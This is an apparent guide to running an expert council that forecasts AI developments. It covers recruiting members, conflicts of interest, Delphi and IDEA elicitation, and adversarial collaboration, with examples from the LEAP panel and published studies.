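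The answer options can also influence people's answers. Bouchard thought that LEAP's slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that make coffee and unload dishwashers, and that calling it "slow" might lead people to predict more progress. The LEAP author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Outsiders with different views of AI would be more useful here than a colleague who shares the organizer's views, because they are more likely to notice what the options assume.

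A new reader of the question about OpenAI's loss would probably find gaps in it. Does a preview for selected customers count as a release? If OpenAI rounds its figures to two decimals, does a reported drop from 0.76 to 0.66 count, even though the true drop might be 0.095? Adding a sentence on each point would settle it before the members forecast. After that, everyone would know which members a ruling favored.

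## Choosing members and handling their interests

The organizer needs members from more than one profession to test claims such as the rival explanations for the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Someone who has trained large models can judge whether a company could save up two years of improvements and apply them all at once. A specialist in chips and data centers can estimate whether OpenAI had enough computing power for larger training runs. People who test models for a living know how a small test text or a new tokenizer can distort a score.

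This table is a rough guide, and individuals differ a lot.

| Member | What they bring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Firsthand knowledge of training and of how researchers use AI | Have money and loyalty at stake, and often can't say what they know |
| Chip and data center specialists | How much computing power exists and when more will arrive | May know little about what laboratories do with it, or may sell to them |
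| Independent evaluators | How tests work and how they mislead | Depend on laboratories for access, and may have published results to defend |
| Economists | How output responds when one input grows faster than the others | Most of their data are older than current AI |
| Policy staff | What governments can do and how long it takes | Their employer may already have taken a side |
| Users in industry | Whether a better model changes ordinary work | See one workplace, sometimes with an older model |
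| Superforecasters | Base rates (how often similar things have happened) and careful probabilities | Take many technical details on trust |

Superforecasters are not neutral on every question, even if they may look like the neutral members. In early 2026, Good Judgment, the company that maintains the main list of superforecasters, objected to a summary of a survey about when AI would forecast better than they do. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report is more nuanced than the summary. That may be right, but the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

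### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found its members

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published account of how to recruit AI experts. It describes the design of LEAP, a survey panel. In the survey's first three waves, which began in June 2025, 339 experts completed at least one questionnaire: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. A council can borrow LEAP's recruitment methods but not its way of working, because LEAP's experts answer alone.

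The Forecasting Research Institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It found computer scientists through citation counts and reviewers' ratings of conference papers, which helped it reach younger researchers. For economists, it used citations, AI conferences and an existing panel of prominent economists. Industry members came from the author lists of leading models and the technical staff of well-funded AI companies, and policy researchers came from think tanks. The institute also let invitees recommend others, asking each for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. A council could do the same for free.

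Few of the people on these lists took part. The published counts work out to about 11% of the policy researchers, 8.5% of the computer scientists and economists, and only 3.5% of the people in industry. Employees of the top AI laboratories were 18% of the original invitees but 8% of the respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, went from 14% to 28%. (The institute defined such ties broadly and counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.)

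To correct for this, the institute gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, and its main results hardly changed. That is reassuring, but weighting only corrects for traits that someone has measured. Laboratory employees who have time for surveys may see less of the most sensitive work than their busier colleagues, and giving their answers more weight would not fix that. A council of ten can't use this method, because doubling the weight of its one laboratory employee's answers would only count the same person's opinion twice.

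LEAP also puts its questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, so the institute can see whether expertise changes the forecasts. The experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. They mostly agreed with the superforecasters, but tended to expect more progress where the two groups differed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall in an earlier tournament. A council could run a small version of this comparison by sending its questions to a few well-informed outsiders.

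Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. A council that gives each profession a seat will gain different kinds of knowledge, but may not get different forecasts. Asking candidates in advance what they think about the story is a safer way to get disagreement.

Each monthly wave has five or six questions, with background data and resolution criteria. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey, and superforecasters earn half as much. Accurate forecasts and good rationales can also win prizes. The institute keeps its criteria for judging rationales secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

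The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third. At those rates, a council that wants ten members after two months should start with thirteen or fourteen.

Losing members also makes it harder to track opinion. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeated surveys of the same people may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show who responds best to new evidence. But if the skeptics quit, the average forecast will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. A council that repeats its questions should therefore compare only the members who answered both times.

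### Why more members may add little

Members who all read the same sources tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a council estimates a number, such as OpenAI's pretraining loss at the end of 2027, and averages the members' answers. Assume that everyone's errors are equally large on average and that any two members' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average's error is then (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of one member. With fully independent members it would be 1/n times as large. So the council is worth this many independent members:

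n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twelve members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8, independent members. Adding people barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Six members with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth three, so a smaller council with more varied sources can be worth more than a larger one.

Experts' errors are likely to be highly correlated on AI news. Almost everyone outside Anthropic who has a view on METR's assessment of the company relies on the same redacted report. If the missing evidence supports the opposite conclusion, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

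*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes an extreme case in which 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters give the same answer and the last gives a very different one. If the last forecaster's errors are unrelated to the others', the average pairwise correlation is 0.9, and a simple average of all 20 answers is worth only 1.1 independent forecasters. If the 19 are counted as one person, the average of their answer and the twentieth is worth two. The dissenter may still be wrong, but the 19 matching answers aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence against the dissenter's answer.

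A new council can't measure r until many of its questions have resolved. Before then, the organizer can ask members to list their main sources for each forecast. If eight of them cite the same newsletter, the next person to invite is someone who doesn't read it or, better, someone with their own data.

Someone can also be independent because they know nothing about the subject. The formula assumes that all members are equally good, but adding bad forecasters can make the average worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament that scored AI forecasting bots against a team of ten professional forecasters, where zero would be a tie. The combined forecast of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while that of all 274 bots scored −12.08. People may differ from bots here, but adding bad forecasters would probably make a council's average worse too.

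### Finding good forecasters without a long record

The most reliable way to find good forecasters is to score thousands of people on a hundred or more questions and keep the top 2%, which is roughly how the original superforecasters were selected, but a new council lacks the people and time to do this. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) calls the lack of past scores the cold start problem. In data from two seasons of a tournament on world politics, tests of intelligence and thinking style taken before the forecasting began helped predict who would be accurate while scores were scarce. As questions resolved, past accuracy became the better predictor.

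Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill and tested some of them on 515 people from the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. They randomly split each person's questions in half. When a sign came from the forecasts themselves, they measured it on one half and accuracy on the other. In the table, 1 would mean a perfect relationship with accuracy and 0 would mean none.

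| Sign | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| First estimates close to the group's consensus | 0.52 |
| Small changes when updating | 0.45 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | About 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Judging by the bottom of the table, résumés are a poor guide to choosing members. Other studies in the review point the same way. Political experts whom officials and journalists consulted more often tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). When physicians predicted the results of clinical trials, those working on a trial were no more accurate than independent observers.

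Agreement with the consensus is a useful sign only if the consensus is roughly right, and on AI it has sometimes been badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A council that chose members for agreeing with the consensus would have selected people who made this mistake, and would also have made their errors more correlated.

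How people update and explain their forecasts is probably a better guide for choosing council members. An organizer could give candidates a few questions that resolve within two months and see who makes frequent, small changes as news arrives. The candidates' rationales would also help. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, people who compared an event with similar past events tended to be more accurate, and people who wrote a lot about the future tended to be less accurate. These correlations were modest, at most about 0.3.

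*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* is a newer option that takes an hour. It combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions and explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. The top 20% of test takers forecast about as well as known superforecasters. But only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a council that set its cutoff there would turn away one in three of them. According to a commentary of the same name in the newsletter Telling the Future, the test is especially useful for identifying the worst forecasters, which suggests using it to screen out weak candidates rather than to rank strong ones.

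Most of this evidence comes from questions about world politics that resolved within a few months. Technical knowledge may matter more for questions about AI. Reasoning tests may matter less, because many AI researchers would probably score near the top, and the tests can't separate candidates who do.

### Money, loyalty and secrets

In its fourth wave, LEAP asked what leading AI companies would be worth per employee. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. When LEAP launched, 20 of its industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Any who owned shares in their employer had a financial interest in the answer, and some may have known more than other panelists about sales or hiring plans.

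A stake does not have to distort a forecast. One private answer among hundreds won't move a share price, and a prize for accuracy gives people a reason to be honest. The temptation is stronger in a small council that publishes its conclusions. Suppose a member owns $2 million in shares and thinks a gloomy verdict could lower the price by 1%. That would cost the member $20,000, about 120 times what LEAP pays an expert for a survey. (The shareholding and the price drop are invented.)

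Sincere bias is probably more common than deliberate slanting. People who doubt a company's prospects are less likely to join it or to accept its shares as pay. It is also hard to know which way to correct for bias, because a laboratory employee might want investors to hear that the models are powerful and regulators to hear that they are under control. Former employees may still own shares or have a grievance.

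Reputation can matter as much as money. Someone who has publicly predicted superintelligence by 2027 will find it embarrassing to give it a 10% chance in front of colleagues, and a well-known skeptic who has come to think it likely will be embarrassed to say so.

Confidentiality causes a different problem, because an honest member may still be unable to explain a forecast. Someone who has read the unredacted version of METR's assessment can't discuss what Anthropic removed. Even a probability given without explanation can reveal confidential information. If an Anthropic employee had given a 97% chance that the company would publish its loss curve by the end of the year, while everyone else said 40%, the others would have guessed that Anthropic had already decided to publish it.

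Government staff can have inside information too. LEAP's ninth survey, which closed on June 10, 2026, asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. On June 12 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This didn't count as a yes, because the models had already been released. An official or an Anthropic employee answering that question on a council might have known that the order was coming.

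Information about a company's finances or products also carries a legal risk. In the United States it is illegal to trade on important nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust, and people who pass such information on for personal benefit can also be liable. This applies to shares in private companies too, including those preparing to list, as Anthropic was in late 2026. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b5-2, a person can take on such a duty by agreeing to keep information confidential, so a council's own confidentiality agreement could restrict what its members may trade. The simplest policy is to tell members not to share this kind of information with the council, and an organizer who wants it anyway needs legal advice.

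### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Each member can list their employer, shareholdings, funding and past public predictions, and say whether they have seen confidential material on the topic. For example, Cotra notes her limited access to METR's assessment of Anthropic, so readers can see what her estimate is based on. Organizers have interests too; Murphy and colleagues name Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, as one of LEAP's funders.

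The council will lose some candidates who refuse to publish their finances. Disclosure also leaves readers to guess how much to discount a forecast. It helps to report the median both with and without the members who have a stake. If the median is 48% with them and 40% without them, readers know that including them raises it by eight points, though they can't tell whether the difference comes from bias or better information.

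Several LEAP members recuse themselves, or sit out a question, when they have inside information. The council then doesn't hear from the best-informed person. In a small council, people can also learn something from a recusal. For example, if an OpenAI employee answers every question except one about a release next month, people will draw conclusions. The council could avoid this with a fixed rule that laboratory employees sit out every question about their own company's unreleased products, whether or not they know anything, but it would then lose some harmless and useful forecasts.

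Payment rules can discourage recusal by accident. According to *About the Forecasting Panel*, the Social Science Prediction Platform offers members $200 for their first six months if they complete forecasts for 80% of the projects. On a council with the same rule, someone who properly recused themselves from a quarter of the questions would lose the whole payment. Counting recusals as completed answers would solve this.

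The Chatham House Rule makes it easier for members to disagree with their employer or with their own past statements, but it leaves no public record of what each member said. It does not protect secrets, because it hides only who spoke.

The last remedy is to choose members from outside the companies in the news. This removes the most direct conflicts of interest but also some relevant knowledge. The clinical trial study suggests that the loss may be smaller than it seems, because being close to a trial didn't make physicians better at predicting its results. But doctors running a trial often don't know which patients are getting the real treatment, whereas laboratory employees may have seen the results everyone else is guessing at. A reasonable compromise is to invite these employees as witnesses who answer the council's questions and leave before the forecasting starts. They can still steer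 the discussion by choosing what to mention, so it is worth inviting witnesses from at least two competing laboratories.

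## Collecting independent estimates before and after discussion

Each member should write down a forecast and the reasons for it before hearing what the other members think. After a discussion, the organizer can't recover what people would have answered without one. If eight members all say 70% after an hour of discussion, they may have arrived at that figure separately, or seven of them may have adopted the opinion of whoever spoke first. Written first estimates let the organizer tell these cases apart.

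Written reasons can also bring out information that only one member has. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and leave out what only one person knows. If only one member has noticed that OpenAI changed its tokenizer and includes this in their written reasons, the facilitator (the person who runs the process) can put it at the top of the agenda.

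### Anchoring, herding and deference

Anchoring means staying too close to a number seen early, even an irrelevant one. Members who read "seven times faster" in the first line of a briefing may give higher forecasts than members who read only the loss figures. The organizer can check for this by leaving the headline number out of half the briefings and comparing the answers, although in a council of ten only a large difference would stand out. People also anchor on their own first estimates, revising them very little after important news.

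Herding means moving toward the majority without a new reason to do so. It brings the forecasts closer together without improving the combined forecast. This is easy to miss because herding can improve members' individual scores. Suppose five members give an event chances of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and it happens. Their Brier scores average 0.38. If they had all moved to the group's average of 40%, each would have scored 0.36, so the typical member would look more accurate, but the council's average forecast would still have been 40%. A fair test of a discussion therefore compares the combined forecast before and after it.

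Deference to status means giving a senior or famous member's opinion more weight than that person's knowledge of the question deserves. It shows up in the data when other members' second estimates move toward that person's first estimate more than toward anyone else's, including on questions where the person turns out to be wrong. Confident people can have the same effect. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that a panelist's confidence may be a sign of status and not a reliable sign of expertise.

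People also move toward the majority because they have learned something, so it helps to ask anyone who changes a forecast by more than ten points which fact or argument changed their mind.

### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would produce. They replaced the meeting with anonymous questionnaires because, according to the Institute for the Future, round-table talks are often spoiled by compromise, strong personalities and deference to senior people.

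*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical version, in which the panelists first say which issues matter and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire. A council that already has its questions can skip this step. Each panelist answers alone. The facilitator then sends everyone the median answer and the range that covers the middle half of the answers, and may ask anyone outside that range to explain why. The panelists read these anonymous explanations and answer again. This process repeats until the answers stop changing much, usually after about three rounds, and the mean or median of the last round becomes the panel's forecast.

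This feedback is "controlled" because panelists learn about each other's views only through the facilitator, so a careless or biased summary can mislead the whole panel. If only the outliers are asked for reasons, a panelist can also avoid writing an explanation by moving closer to the median. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone, partly because people who give the same number may have different reasons for it.

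A Delphi study can end without consensus. According to IFTF, opinions in the early studies usually converged but sometimes split into two camps, and the process then clarified each camp's reasoning. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a two-round "policy Delphi" with 29 European AI experts, whose first round was meant to find the issues they disagreed about most. A council testing competing interpretations of a news story needs something closer to this than to a process that seeks consensus.

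### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a newer relative of Delphi that allows more conversation. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes it in enough detail to copy.

The members first investigate the question on their own and give a private estimate. For a quantity, this has four parts:

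1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best estimate
4. how confident the member is that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

Earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they have to give, say, an 80% range. But the facilitator can't compare one member's 60% range with another's 90% range, so the next step is to rescale them all to 80%. Suppose a member thinks OpenAI's pretraining loss will fall by 0.08 by the end of 2027, with a lowest value of 0.02, a highest value of 0.17 and 60% confidence. The facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60:

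New lowest value = 0.08 − (0.08 − 0.02) × 80/60 = 0.00

New highest value = 0.08 + (0.17 − 0.08) × 80/60 = 0.20

The conversion is rough, and members can change the new range if it doesn't match what they believe. In a simpler version for yes-or-no events, members give a lowest, highest and best probability.

The facilitator then shows members a chart of all the estimates and comments under code names. In the discussion, members at both ends of the chart explain their reasoning, and the group looks for counterarguments and for words that members have understood differently. Each member then gives a second private estimate. The facilitator combines these, most simply by averaging the lowest, best and highest values separately, though *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* notes mixed evidence on whether that is the best method.

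### When anonymity helps and when it hides expertise

Anonymity is most useful when members have something to lose by being honest, such as a job or a public reputation.

A drawback of anonymous comments is that members can't see who knows what. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) showed panelists unsigned comments from other experts. One expert, commenting on AI systems that pursue their own goals, doubted that current tools were advanced enough to form any. Another argued that severe problems remained probable even with countermeasures because models were developing so fast. A reader might want to know whether either expert had ever studied how models behave, but couldn't tell from an unsigned comment.

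A council can keep estimates anonymous while letting people sign their arguments. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* describes a version of this, in which participants discussed their thinking but scored the issues anonymously both before and after. The organizers didn't ask for consensus because they didn't want peer pressure to distort anyone's judgment. Anonymity works less well when the arguments reveal who gave which number. If only one person argued for 5%, members can probably guess who gave the lowest estimate, even if it's listed under a code name.

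### Evidence that discussion improves accuracy

Rowe and Wright counted the experiments that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in one. Other comparisons used "statistical groups", in which researchers average the estimates of people who never interact. Delphi was more accurate in twelve of these, less accurate in two and tied in two. These counts don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. Many of the participants were students answering almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, so it's hard to say how well the results apply to experts judging AI news. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), an earlier review by the same researchers, found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

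Hemming and colleagues provide effect sizes for IDEA. They asked 76 people, many of them marine researchers, to predict 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including water temperatures and the density of a coral-eating starfish, and randomly divided them into eight groups. A total of 58 people stayed for the second round, and 13 of the questions could later be scored. On the researchers' measure of error, where lower is better, the results were:

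| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group average | 0.031 | 0.027 |

Averaging the first estimates removed about a quarter of the typical individual's error. The second round removed about 13% of the remaining error. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 77% of the time, up from 69%.

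The individual results look more impressive. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of this gain probably came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant first estimated the starfish density at 60 per survey run, apparently confusing it with the percentage of coral cover, and lowered the estimate to 0.6 during the discussion. The true value was 0.14. Better wording might have prevented the mistake, so a council that first tests its questions on outsiders may gain less from discussion.

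The study also had no control group of people who revised their estimates without feedback, so second thoughts alone might explain part of the improvement. Herding doesn't seem to have been a big problem, since the median participant changed only three of their 13 best estimates. That looks more like anchoring on first answers.

The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to online teams that could share information and debate their reasoning. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the teams were on average 23% more accurate than the individuals in the first year. This is good evidence that working together can help. But the teams were in contact for months, so a single discussion might help much less, and some of the benefit may have come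 from people trying harder when teammates were watching.

The most relevant use of IDEA for a council may be predicting which published research findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the work, since judging whether a laboratory's announced result is robust is a similar task. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who developed and use IDEA, reports that the protocol has helped experts make accurate predictions about replication.

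### When discussion doesn't help

In experiments that began at RAND in 1968, face-to-face discussion made groups' estimates less accurate more often than not. The participants were university students answering general knowledge questions, and people who are all guessing can't learn much from each other. A 1971 study that Rowe and Wright describe supports this explanation. Naval personnel and computing company staff became more accurate over successive rounds on questions about their own fields, but less accurate on other questions.

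The type of feedback matters too. Two studies in Rowe and Wright's review found that Delphi feedback was no better, or even worse, than asking people to answer again without feedback. Most feedback in such experiments consisted only of averages, which show what the majority thinks but not why. In their own 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants averages, some the other people's reasons, and some no feedback. Participants who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but only their changes tended to be improvements.

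Adding more rounds or people has limited value. One study in the review found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while another found improvement up to the fourth. Bolger and colleagues found that group size affected how often people revised their forecasts, but not how much the forecasts improved. In the reef study, the average of all 58 people's estimates was no better than that of the typical group of five to nine. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group so that enough remain after some drop out.

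These results suggest that averaging independent estimates improves accuracy more reliably than discussion does, and that accuracy usually improves a little more when people who know the subject share their reasons. They don't support holding a long meeting just to get everyone to agree.

### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri and colleagues used Delphi to compare 24 risks from AI, including discrimination, fraud and new weapons. They recruited 272 experts and held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds, and a dropout rate of 21% is good for this method. *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025), which proposes combining small panels with a language model, cites reports of Delphi studies that lost more than 90% of their participants.

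Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The average expert gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments took no additional measures, and a 12% chance if they took pragmatic ones.

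These probabilities are averages, not a consensus. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were, and they also had different priorities. When asked to choose up to three top concerns, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule only to the questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, which used five-point scales. The rule required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly, though the second figure is 50% in the study's supplement.

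The experts reached consensus on 81% of the actor and risk pairs with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may be arithmetic. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half of the experts chose 5, which nearly meets the requirement for matching answers. A median of 3 can occur with fewer matching answers, because the other ratings can lie on both sides of it.

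Saeri and colleagues published the final ratings but no measure of how much views changed between rounds, so it is unclear whether three rounds achieved more than one would have. The data are public, so someone could check. Later rounds also showed the experts their earlier answers already filled in. This saved time but made keeping the old answer the easiest option, which may have encouraged anchoring.

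### Why agreement isn't evidence of accuracy

If ten members agree that an event is 90% likely and it doesn't happen, all ten get a Brier score of 0.81. A consensus rule can't detect an error that everyone shares. Speed and Metwally also point out that Delphi studies typically use arbitrary thresholds, such as 70% or 80% agreement, so whether a panel "reached consensus" can depend on which threshold the researchers chose.

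Agreement can also grow without anyone learning anything, if members follow the group or dissenters quit. *Delphi Critique*, an early attack on the Delphi method, describes its results as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". That seems too harsh for studies in which people exchange reasons, but it fairly describes what could happen when panelists see only a median and have to justify departing from it.

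People can even agree on a number while thinking of different events. In the risk study, two experts could both have given a 20% chance of catastrophe while one imagined $100 billion in losses from cybercrime and the other a pandemic from an engineered virus. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that their panelists were AI risk specialists who had no record of accurate forecasting and may be more worried than other experts.

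Agreement among experts lends some support to an interpretation when it appears in their first private estimates and their rationales cite different evidence. It lends much less support if it appears only after discussion and everyone repeats the same argument.

### A timetable of two or three days

Collecting answers for the risk study took three months, and the results came out the following June. The reef study took five weeks, including two weeks for the first estimates and ten days for discussion by email. AI news can move faster. Anthropic published its loss curve less than two weeks after OpenAI did, so a council that followed the reef study's schedule would still have been collecting first estimates when part of the answer arrived. Sarma and colleagues similarly think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

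A meeting can produce forecasts within hours, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* notes, and Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace their five weeks. A council with standing members could do most of the work online:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | The organizer sends a one-page statement of the facts and three or four questions with resolution criteria. |
| Day 1, evening | Members privately submit lowest, highest and best probabilities, with a short rationale and their main sources. |
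| Day 2, morning | The facilitator corrects unclear wording and sends everyone the anonymous estimates and all the rationales. |
| Day 2, afternoon | Members discuss the largest differences for 90 minutes, starting with facts that only one person mentioned. |
| Day 3, noon | Members privately submit second estimates and say what changed their minds. |

The first evening should be long enough for most people, since LEAP's experts typically finished a slightly longer survey in less than an hour. But if the facilitator changes a question's meaning on the second morning, members need to redo their first estimates for that question before the call.

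The short version drops a third round, which may not matter much, and leaves less time for research, which probably matters more. Nobody can build a model of OpenAI's computing supply in an evening. There is also little time to test the questions on outsiders, so participants will spend more of the discussion working out what the questions mean. The short version also favors people who are free that week. Laboratory staff may be busiest just after a release, and someone on the other side of the world may miss the call.

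The organizer can prepare and test question wording in advance for common types of news, such as a benchmark record or a claimed speedup. Members who miss the call can read a written summary before giving their second estimate. For questions that won't resolve for a year, the organizer can collect another private estimate a month later, once members have had time to look at the data.

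## Running an adversarial discussion in good faith

If a council's first estimates fall into two distant camps, each camp may just repeat its case in an ordinary discussion. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents instead work together to design a test of their disagreement and publish the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method because he disliked the usual exchange in academic journals, where one side publishes a critique, the other replies, and almost nobody admits a mistake.

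Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman set out a protocol for adversarial collaboration and tried it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about when people mistakenly judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and Mellers acted as arbiter. Their experiments didn't settle the matter, so each of them wrote a separate discussion for the joint article. A later attempt went better. Kahneman had reported that everyday happiness levels off above an income of about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. They reanalyzed the data with Mellers in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023) and found that happiness levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people.

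In *Adversarial Collaboration: The Next Science Reform*, Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock later argued that the method should become routine in social science. They ask opponents to describe their disagreement in terms both sides accept, agree on a fair test, and publish together no matter who turns out to be right.

### Rules for a council

A council can adapt this to a dispute over news with four rules.

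1. Each side restates the other's case until the other side accepts the restatement.
2. Before new evidence arrives, each side writes down what would count against its own view, and by how much.
3. A moderator with no stake in the answer keeps the record.
4. The council publishes any remaining dissent in the dissenters' own words.

For example, council members may disagree about whether OpenAI's pretraining loss fell because AI was assisting the research or because the company was catching up. A member who favors the AI-assistance explanation would first restate the catching-up explanation until its supporters recognize it as their own view. Those supporters might then write that a further fall of 0.10 in the loss by the end of 2027 would lower their confidence in their explanation from 50% to 22%.

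The moderator's record matters because people misremember what they predicted, or find new reasons why a disappointing result doesn't count. To account for this, the 2001 protocol has the arbiter write down the predictions and lets each side propose one more experiment after seeing the first results. It also has the participants agree in advance on the length of any separate discussions, so that nobody can overshadow the joint findings with a long objection.

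### Devil's advocates and public debates

If all the members of a council agree, the organizer could appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the shared view whatever they personally believe. This seems to be better than nothing. Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than an unchallenged expert recommendation.

Real dissent appears to work better than an appointed devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate. In a companion experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of new arguments for what they already believed, which may explain the difference. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) had small groups make an investment decision and choose what to read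 about it. Groups whose members truly disagreed chose more balanced reading, and a devil's advocate helped less. These studies used short tasks unrelated to AI, but they suggest it's worth some effort to find a person who really holds the missing view.

A public debate has real opponents, but it rewards them for persuading the audience and makes concessions embarrassing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, have tried several formats with the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. The team's long rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues against six of their theses. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan declined to answer point by point because the rebuttal had misidentified their cruxes. Its key disagreement was about recursive self-improvement,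 which they had barely mentioned because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI systems, where better technical design can't remove them.

The participants prefer moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. They say that people can correct a misunderstanding at once, and that they feel free to ask stupid questions because they edit the conversation before publishing it. This is only their impression, but it supports holding the discussion in private and publishing the record afterwards.

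### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project

The largest adversarial collaboration on AI risk, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

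The two groups argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The two groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The pair summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators joined most of the calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange turned combative. The participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and also asked four questions that participants spent about an hour on.

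The estimates of the chance of catastrophe barely moved.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

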